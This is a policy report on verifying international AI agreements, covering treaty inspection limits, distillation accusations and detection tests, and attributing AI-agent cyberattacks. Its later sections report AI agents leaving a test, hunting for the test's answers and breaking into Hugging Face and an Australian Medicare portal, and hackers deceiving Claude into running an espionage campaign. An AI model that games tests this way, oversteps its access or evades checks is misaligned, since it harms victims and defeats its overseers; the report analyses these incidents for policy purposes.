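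The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stronger checks, but Syria shows their limits. After Syria joined in 2013, inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities it had declared. They never accepted the declaration as complete, and 19 of the 26 problems they raised remain open. The government fell in December 2024, and in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). More than 100 other locations may have been part of the programme. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* records the destruction of 42 munitions in August.

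Inspectors had correctly doubted the declaration for more than a decade without finding what was missing. They made progress once a new government let them visit sites, interview former weapons experts and copy thousands of pages of documents. They also had physical evidence from buried barrels, which still contained traces of a chemical warfare agent. An AI laboratory can erase its files and leave no such evidence.

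The Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at short notice, anywhere on another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. No member has requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. Members have preferred missions arranged case by case. One plausible reason is that an accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and help clear the suspect.

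In May 2025, 51 of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had not named a point of entry for inspectors. Even after inspectors arrive, the treaty gives the host up to 108 hours to let them into the site. That delay may be acceptable for chemicals, which leave residues, but it would give a laboratory enough time to wipe a computer. An AI agreement would need faster access or records that the laboratory could not alter.

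### When AI does the research

Today a secret research project needs both experts and compute. If AI systems could do all the work, compute would be enough, and inspectors would lose much of the evidence they get from people. There would be no recruits whose absence colleagues might notice, and few people who could be interviewed or report the project. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. If one copy needs eight H100s, a hidden site with 800 could run 100 copies, each working on several problems at once. Smaller models can run on consumer hardware.

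Automating research would make some checks easier. A government could record everything an AI system reads and writes while doing research, whereas doing the same to a human researcher would raise serious legal and moral objections. On a monitored cluster, software could search these records for forbidden work, much as companies already screen conversations for help with biological weapons. But automation would also make hidden laboratories harder to find, because research by AI needs so few chips. Scher therefore thinks such monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

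A hidden site's progress would depend on whether its AI researchers ran short of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that attempts to measure how well extra labour can replace experimental compute have been inconclusive. They roughly estimate that, since coding agents appeared, each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9%, and they think this figure has been rising. In their model, it would have to be at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Below that level, a site with a fixed number of chips would still make progress, but at a declining rate.

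### The argument of "The Closing Window"

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide they want to. He imagines an agreement that bans training runs above a certain size, gathers chips into monitored data centres and restricts research that would undermine the ban. He identifies 15 developments that could make such an agreement unworkable and judges how easily governments could undo each one.

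| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods that need less training compute; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can spread by itself |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training spread across many small sites; failure of research limits; society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power |
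| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of verification; weak enforcement |

Several of these developments make others worse. If chips are scattered and untracked, for example, every improvement in algorithms makes more of the hidden ones useful. Monitoring would suddenly become much harder once a dangerous model existed, because a finished model needs only a few chips to run, and governments would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and no developer can prove to a rival state that it has erased them all. Barnett sees no reliable way to tell when the last chance to act is near, so he advises governments to act early.

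His case depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list slower ones too, including 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The difference is enormous when compared with the five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues think states need before they can verify rules on data-centre computing. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now requires about 8,000 H100s for a year. Five years later it would require:

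| Yearly fall in the compute needed | H100s needed for a year, after five years |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | about 1,050 |
| 2.5-fold | about 80 |
| 3-fold | about 33 |
| 10-fold | less than one |

At the slowest rate, the equipment would arrive while the sites that mattered were still fairly large, but at threefold or more they would already be too small to find. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most gains depend on scale, a cap on compute would slow the decline, because researchers could neither discover nor use many of the best improvements. Barnett's earlier paper suggests that a cap could also speed the decline, by pushing researchers toward methods suited to small computers. Nobody has observed AI research under such a cap, so both effects are still predictions.

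Barnett also assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep running. Yet his definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes any model that can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. By October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing almost half of the research tasks in one category on their own. Whether that counts as substantial help is a matter of judgement. On a strict reading it does, and the most important part of the window has already closed. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining gives some support to a looser reading, which would leave more time.

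Not all of Barnett's trends weaken checks. Verification equipment is improving, and an alarming incident could make governments accept inspections that they now refuse. Barnett classes that refusal as reversible, citing the intrusive nuclear inspections that Washington and Moscow accepted despite deep distrust. His argument is strongest for released models and published algorithms, which no one can take back later.

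### What would slow the decline

Barnett recommends five policies that stop short of restraining AI now:

- *Track existing chips.* New chips would report their location at all times, and small buyers would rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips.
- *Keep chip production concentrated.* Governments would sell chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept later verification.
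- *Develop monitoring equipment.* States would pay for devices that can tell training from inference and withstand a hostile government.
- *Track AI capabilities.* Developers would have to report their models' abilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips.
- *Begin diplomacy.* The United States and China would tell each other where their major data centres are and what their unreleased models can do.

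The policy on chip production could undermine the diplomacy. China is building its own chip industry partly because the United States restricts its access to foreign equipment, and tighter restrictions would give it another reason to do so and to doubt American motives. Chip tracking and monitoring equipment would be more useful to both sides, since each could try them at home first.

None of the five would do much to slow algorithmic progress. Scher's proposal to keep algorithms and data from spreading comes closer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that if frontier companies keep their innovations to themselves, smaller developers may catch up much more slowly. But a valuable algorithm can be simple enough to explain in a conversation, so it is hard to guard. Greater secrecy would also make it harder for Washington and Beijing to judge each other's progress, unless they exchanged information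 about capabilities, as Barnett recommends. They could do that without revealing how their models work, though each would still need some way to check what the other reported.

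## Tracing where a rival's capability came from

American and Chinese laboratories could reach the same level of AI within weeks of each other without either copying the other, though each government may suspect it. People with similar goals, tools and reading often make the same discovery independently. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic. American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977 without knowing about the British work, which stayed secret until 1997.

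A laboratory can reach a rival's level by at least six routes.

| Route | Evidence that would point to it | Why the evidence may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Dated records of experiments, including failures, and earlier versions of the model | The rival holds the records and can forge or withhold them |
| Published research and open models | A design, or weights, that match something public | Both sides read the same papers |
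| Hired staff | Copied files, or a new method soon after a researcher changes jobs | People also take general skills with them |
| Distillation | Mass questioning of the other side's model, and a new model that resembles it | Much of the internet is now AI-written, so any model may pick up another's style |
| Stolen weights | Signs of a break-in, and weights that nearly match | A thief can use the model in secret |
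| Smuggled or rented chips | Customs, cloud and power records | Chips explain how a state could train a model, but not where it got its methods |

Developers may combine these routes and describe only part of what they did. In November 2023 a model from the Chinese start-up 01.AI topped a ranking of open models. Some of the model's technology came from Meta's LLaMA, according to The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*, but 01.AI's founder, Lee Kai-Fu, said the company had trained the model from scratch on its own data. Both statements can be true, because a developer can train new weights for a published network design.

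Chinese developers also have considerable resources of their own. Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* describes a network of state-financed laboratories and a semiconductor fund that has spent nearly $100 billion since 2014. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

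The best evidence of stolen weights is likely to be in the victim's network records. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. A thief who slowed the transfer to 10 megabits per second to attract less attention would need about nine days. Google warned in September 2026 that hackers increasingly target model weights and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. But the main American accusations that year were about distillation.

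### How distillation works

The developer collects a large set of questions, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher) and keeps the good answers. It then trains its own model (the student) to reproduce them. If *xᵢ* is a question, *yᵢ* is the teacher's answer and *N* is the number of pairs, training adjusts the student's weights to minimise:

L = −(1/*N*) Σ log p(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

Distillation trains a student model to give a teacher model's answers. The student learns the teacher's phrasing along with its reasoning, so distillation can leave traces. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own answers, which probably leaves fewer traces.

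Even a few thousand answers from another developer's model can be worth collecting as training data. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. Reuters described the project in a November 2026 report, which NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

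How much a student model gains depends on the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model on worked solutions from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its accuracy on school-level word problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% when it trained on questions and final answers alone. On harder competition problems it reached 12–16%, compared with 11% from training on final answers alone. The student had three billion parameters, so a large Chinese model might learn much more from the same material.

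Companies now hide much of their models' reasoning to make copying harder. Distillers have looked for ways around this, such as asking the teacher model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how Anthropic linked each campaign to a company.

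| Company | Exchanges | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, network infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

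Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers, who spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Other companies made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, and Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Euronext reported the accusation from a letter that Reuters had seen.

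This is hard to spot one account at a time. In the Alibaba case, accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. The daily rate would be higher for accounts that were open for only part of the period. The evidence is in what the accounts have in common, such as payment cards, timing and near-identical questions.

The most detailed government accusation so far is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September by three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and alleges that since at least late 2024 they have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". A White House memo in April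 had not gone that far. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

The advisory lists which American models each company allegedly used and for what, but not the data behind those conclusions. It also describes signs for companies to look for. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), these include accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their usage limits almost immediately.

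Parts of the advisory are hard to take literally. It says DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1's release in January. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but the stated period would still be wrong. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on. Neither point refutes the main accusation, for which the companies' account records are better evidence.

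China rejected the American complaints. Its embassy in Washington called them a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", and its foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that the six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

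Chinese officials had been more specific in private talks in Chengdu in July, where they defended distillation as a standard development technique, according to an American official quoted in a Reuters report published by NDTV. The official said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

Distillation is a standard technique that companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict this, but breaking those terms is not necessarily illegal, and American export controls did not cover it in June 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026). The practice is not limited to Chinese companies. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train models, according to Engadget's *US authorities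 accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

Beijing's role is also less clear than the advisory's wording might suggest. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents and found that government policy encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but does not instruct companies to distil American models.

Even complete account records can establish only that a company collected answers, not that it trained on them or gained much from doing so. The records also belong to the accuser, and Beijing has no way to check them. An independent test would have to start from the finished Chinese model.

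### What the finished model can reveal

Stolen weights would be the easiest kind of copying to prove if an examiner could compare both files. *SELF* (2025) computes a "fingerprint" from mathematical properties of the weights. The fingerprint of a Llama 2 model stayed close to the original's even after the model had been retrained so heavily that it worked badly. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) explains that direct comparisons are less dependable if the thief rearranges the weights or changes the network's shape. Access is a larger obstacle, because a state that had stolen a model would be unlikely to publish it, and the victim would not want to hand over its own weights. Isolated computers that release only a verdict, like those proposed for checking data centres, could in principle overcome the victim's reluctance.

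Without the weights, testers have to rely on what the model writes. Researchers have tried several approaches:

- *Matching responses.* Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model is a modified version of another. They give both the same random prompts and check whether their next words agree more often than those of unrelated models.
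- *Comparison with an earlier version.* Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for a teacher. They measure how much more probable the suspect finds each candidate's answers than its own earlier version did:

score = log p(answer | suspect) − log p(answer | earlier version)

- *Grammar.* Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, compare sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They need only the text that the models produce.
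- *Watermarks.* A company can use a secret key to bias its model's choice of words in a pattern that readers do not notice. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, test whether a student trained on such text has inherited the pattern.

| Test | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Missed 10–20% of derived models; 5–10% of its positive verdicts were wrong | Similar training data can cause false alarms |
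| Rawat and colleagues | Named the right teacher for all 19 students in controlled tests | Needs an earlier version and word probabilities; assumes one teacher |
| Jang and colleagues | Named the right teacher for all 12 released models | All 12 descend from two models with the same teacher |
| Chang and colleagues | Caught 79% or 45% of students, depending on the watermark's settings, with 0.1% false alarms | No better than chance if 10% or less of the training data had the watermark |

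These results are better than they would have been two years earlier, but they come from favourable conditions. Even if the 12 models in the grammar test had been independent, 12 successes would be compatible with an error rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence. They were not independent, so the uncertainty is greater.

Small changes in the conditions can also make a test fail. When Rawat and colleagues scored answers without an earlier version for comparison, they identified no students of two of the three teachers. Jang and colleagues tried the full method on their 12 models. It got all 12 right with mathematical questions, but none with one set of conversational questions and only four with another. When the earlier version had already learned from the teacher, the method found the teacher in only two or three cases.

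Watermarks have similar weaknesses. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught every student model when the test questions covered the kind of mathematics the students had copied, but only 5% of them when the questions covered programming. Further training on ordinary examples cut detection to 1% or 16%, but further training with reinforcement learning did not make the students harder to detect. Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026, which is too late for the campaigns in the September advisory because they involved earlier models.

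A state would seriously try to deceive the tester, but no one in these experiments did, and Nikolić and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. To hide the source, a distiller could mix several teachers, have another model rewrite the answers, or train further on its own data. Most of the tested students were also far smaller than frontier models. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) reports 100% accuracy, but on similarly small research models.

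Some resemblances between models are visible without special methods. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models which developer's model had written a text. The best correctly identified the developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other developers' models. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 for GPT.

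The Kimi result fits the advisory, which says Moonshot took a lot of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. The Qwen result fits less well with Anthropic's statement that Alibaba ran the largest known campaign against Claude. Alibaba may have used Claude mainly for programming, which would not affect how Qwen writes stories, or style may be poor evidence of where a model's abilities came from.

A model can also inherit a resemblance indirectly. If a Chinese company trains a model on the output of another Chinese model that learned from Claude, the new model may resemble Claude even though the company never used Claude. Rawat and colleagues describe the lineages of today's models as heavily entangled, and they had trouble finding pairs they could be sure were unrelated.

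### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The American official in the Reuters report said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave a measurement.

Circumstantial evidence supports Washington's view. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot's queries to Claude concentrated on reasoning, tool use and programming, the areas where Kimi K3's reported results were later strongest. But every leading developer prioritizes these areas, so Moonshot would probably have concentrated on them anyway. The study does not establish how much of a frontier model's value a distiller can recover.

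The amount of copied data also does not show how much of a rival's capability came from copying. DeepSeek says that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion tokens of copied answers would be less than 0.1% of that, although good examples late in training can have a disproportionate effect. Anthropic attributed the most copying to MiniMax, with almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but two months later CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ranked a DeepSeek model as the most capable Chinese model it had examined. DeepSeek may have taken more from other American companies, or hidden its activity better.

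Even perfect data might not identify a main cause, because the routes reinforce each other. Suppose that a laboratory's model would get the following scores:

| What the laboratory uses | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither copied answers nor its own improvements | 100 |
| Copied answers only | 105 |
| Its own improvements only | 110 |
| Both | 130 |

The total gain is 30 points. The laboratory would lose 20 of those points without the copied answers, so an American official could truthfully say that two-thirds of the gain depended on distillation. It would lose 25 without its own improvements, so a Chinese engineer could truthfully say that five-sixths depended on those. The shares add up to 150% because much of the gain required both the copied answers and the improvements.

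Real cases tend to combine copying with a rival's own work. A distiller needs a good model to start from, engineers who can choose the right questions, and computing power. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, some of which may be smuggled or rented. The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 closely followed an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow, but Soviet scientists and factories still had to produce the plutonium and make the bomb work.

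The best test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the American models' answers. Only the Chinese developer could do that, and it would have little reason to publish the result. The next best evidence would come from cutting off access. If American companies blocked most distillation, chip supplies stayed about the same, and the gap then widened, Washington's explanation would look stronger.

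### What each answer would mean for policy

A Chinese model that nearly matches an American one can support opposite policies, depending on how its developer got the capability. Anthropic argues that people wrongly take such models as proof that export controls have failed, when the models depend in significant part on American ones. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it supports the controls and competes with the companies it accuses, but its logic is sound. A government can try to stop a rival from copying, but if the rival made the discovery itself, the effort to deny it the capability has failed, and better security at American laboratories would not take the capability away.

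Each kind of copying also needs a different remedy. The remedy for stolen weights is tighter network security and checks on staff. The three agencies recommend countering distillation with stronger identity checks and information sharing between companies. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which could harm legitimate customers who are wrongly suspected. If a rival learned from published research, the only remedy is to publish less, which would also slow researchers at home.

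How a rival gained a capability also affects forecasts of its progress, since a state that copied one model may have to copy the next. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. If Washington mistook a Chinese laboratory's own discovery for copying, it would underestimate the laboratory's ability to match American advances independently.

If rivals reached a new threshold at nearly the same time, the timing would narrow the possible explanations. A laboratory can't distil a model it can't query, and American companies have held back their strongest models for months. If a Chinese laboratory matched such a model before anyone outside the company could use it, the laboratory could not have done so by distilling that model, although copying earlier models might have brought it close. The remaining explanations would be stolen weights,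 leaked methods or the laboratory's own work. An investigation that found no break-in or leak would favour the laboratory's own work only modestly, because a capable intelligence service would have tried to leave no trace.

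## Telling an AI accident from a state attack

A government can take months to investigate where a rival's model came from, but it may have only days to decide who disabled part of its power grid. That decision is harder when the attacker was an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. A state or criminals may have ordered the attack, or an ordinary company's agent may have gone beyond its instructions during a test, as happened several times in 2026.

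### How investigators identify an attacker

Investigators try to establish which machines an attack came from, who was using them, and whether a government was behind it. Government involvement matters legally as well as politically, because international law generally holds a state responsible for private hackers only if it instructed, directed or controlled them. No single clue proves that involvement, so investigators combine several, but most of these clues are weaker evidence when AI agents are involved.

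| Clue | What investigators look for | What changes when AI agents do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Servers and accounts that a known group has used before | Agents can open and abandon accounts very quickly, or work through other people's |
| Tools | Malicious software that only one group has | Agents can use freely available tools or write new code for each target |
| Timing | Activity that follows one country's working hours and holidays | Agents work day and night |
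| Habits | Spelling mistakes, comments in the code, favourite methods | Many users of the same model may show the same habits |
| Motive | Who gains from the attack | An agent may break in for a reason that benefits nobody |
| Intelligence | Intercepted messages, or an informant who knows of the order | An accident involves no order, so there is nothing to find |

Secret intelligence is still the best evidence of a state attack, but it can hardly prove that an incident was an accident. If American agencies intercept no order from Beijing, either Beijing gave none or the agencies missed it.

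Hackers were planting false clues long before AI agents existed. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The hackers had included code that pointed to North Korea, but the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

A model's country of origin is weak evidence of who used it in an attack. In 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude, an American model. How the attacker got access matters more. If hackers use a model through its developer's own service, the developer has a record of their instructions, but no outsider has one if they download the weights and run the model on their own machines. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the hacking ability of its own agents soon, so investigators will probably have such records less often.

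RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. As accidents become more common, any given intrusion is more likely to have been one. But a state that ordered an attack could then more plausibly blame a faulty agent.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how officials might handle such a case in its Robot Insurgency exercise, part of the same series as Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions held that year, in which a total of 50 participants played the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts.

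In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Participants had to recommend a response without being told who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had begun to take over factories.

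All four groups discussed who was most likely to be responsible, and what they wanted to do depended heavily on the answer:

- *China.* Participants considered this an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also keep China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- *Terrorists.* They wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- *An uncontrolled AI.* They wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

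The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. Participants therefore also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. These measures would give them more time, but participants worried about further attacks and said this uncertainty would push them to respond more aggressively. A slow investigation could therefore make escalation more likely even if nobody reached a wrong conclusion.

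Participants had no quick way to analyse an AI model, trace an agent to its owner, or tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They noted that most people with the skills to do this are employed by AI companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about the agents' behaviour. They also had no ready way to shut down only the most dangerous systems.

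RAND chose to emphasise loss of control, so the exercise can't be used to judge how likely that is compared with a state attack. The scenario also made the participants' task easier by giving them a definite answer after a week. Real incidents are a better guide to how quickly investigators can find an answer.

### A state-linked campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to try to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the hackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. In one example, it worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results.

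Several of the usual clues were weak. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools, and AI did most of the work. But Anthropic could see from the conversations that people had chosen the targets, told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, and approved each major step. That is strong evidence that the campaign was deliberate.

Anthropic's evidence that China was behind the campaign is harder to assess. The report attributes it to a "Chinese state-sponsored group" without explaining how Anthropic reached that conclusion. MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues hacking campaigns, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus". Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep its evidence private, since publishing it would help the hackers avoid detection next time. But without that evidence, neither Beijing nor a third country deciding whom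 to believe could check the accusation.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how much a capable victim could find out alone. AI tools helped the company reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. It knew which credentials the intruder had touched, but not who was responsible or which model they had used. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one without restrictions. The company reported the case to the police.

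The agents belonged to OpenAI. They ran mainly on an unreleased research model, which the company was testing for hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. They got out onto the internet and looked for the test's answers instead of solving it as intended. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face could easily have mistaken the break-in for espionage.

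OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, an alert on 19 July led its staff to an outside account where its agents had been storing material. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials there and contacted the company again. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

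OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test but said there was no need to stop it. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026). OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers thought the probing went further than OpenAI's report described.

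Two outside experts attributed the May activity to OpenAI's agents because it matched the agents' known behaviour, "to a tee" according to one of them. Such behavioural matches may become a useful new kind of evidence, but an attacker could imitate the agents, because OpenAI and others have published detailed accounts of how they behaved.

Whether the breach was an accident is disputed. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objects that people chose to switch off the safeguards and that the agents followed their instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, stresses that the agents carried out the attack almost entirely on their own. Both points can be true, because OpenAI told its agents to hack but did not tell them to hack Hugging Face. A foreign government hit by such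 an attack might accept that nobody intended it and still hold the company responsible, or the state that was supposed to regulate it.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

The breach of an Australian government website went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), OpenAI gave an agent an internal test that involved researching public spending on medicine. When the agent could not get some of the data it was looking for, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. The portal held only aggregate statistics and no patients' medical histories, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

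Government systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI found it on 11 August, while reviewing its agents' past behaviour after the Hugging Face breach, but did not tell the government until 10 September. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Documents released in November show that the warning then moved slowly through the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had emailed a mailbox the public uses to report security flaws. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

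Australia did not have to work out who was responsible for the intrusion into a government health system, because OpenAI admitted it was. If Australia's own staff had found the intrusion in June, they would have seen an unknown party breaking in, and no one at OpenAI could have told them then that it was an accident.

### Why the answer may come too late

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer connected it to its model | When the developer told the victims | When the public learned who was responsible |
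|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | Detected in mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days of detection | 13 November 2025 |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September |

For Medicare, 54 days passed before discovery and another 30 before notice. The total of 84 days is not unusually slow for attribution. The FBI took 25 days to publicly blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and the American and British governments took almost eight months to blame Russia for the 2017 NotPetya malware.

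A military response can come much faster. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, soon after blocking their cyberattack. This is an extreme case because the two sides were already exchanging fire, but it shows that a government can retaliate within days. A government may also feel it has to act before the next attack. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between when a software flaw is detected and when it is exploited had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*; OpenAI's email about the Medicare flaw sat unread for more than three times that long.

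In the Hugging Face case, attribution came nine days after the first break-in to the production systems, under unusually good conditions. Both companies were American, kept detailed records and were willing to compare them. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese laboratory, its staff might have feared American sanctions or needed Beijing's permission to speak. The American victim might not have known whom to ask, and might not have believed the answer. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September could help the two sides make contact, but someone would still have to supply the evidence.

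### Giving agents an identity

Developers could make their agents identifiable by attaching a signed code to everything the agents send over the internet. Only someone with the company's secret key could produce a valid signature, and a public registry would show whom to contact. Hugging Face's records happened to include the name of an OpenAI server, but Hugging Face learned that OpenAI was responsible only when the two companies compared their findings. With a signed code, it might have identified OpenAI days earlier.

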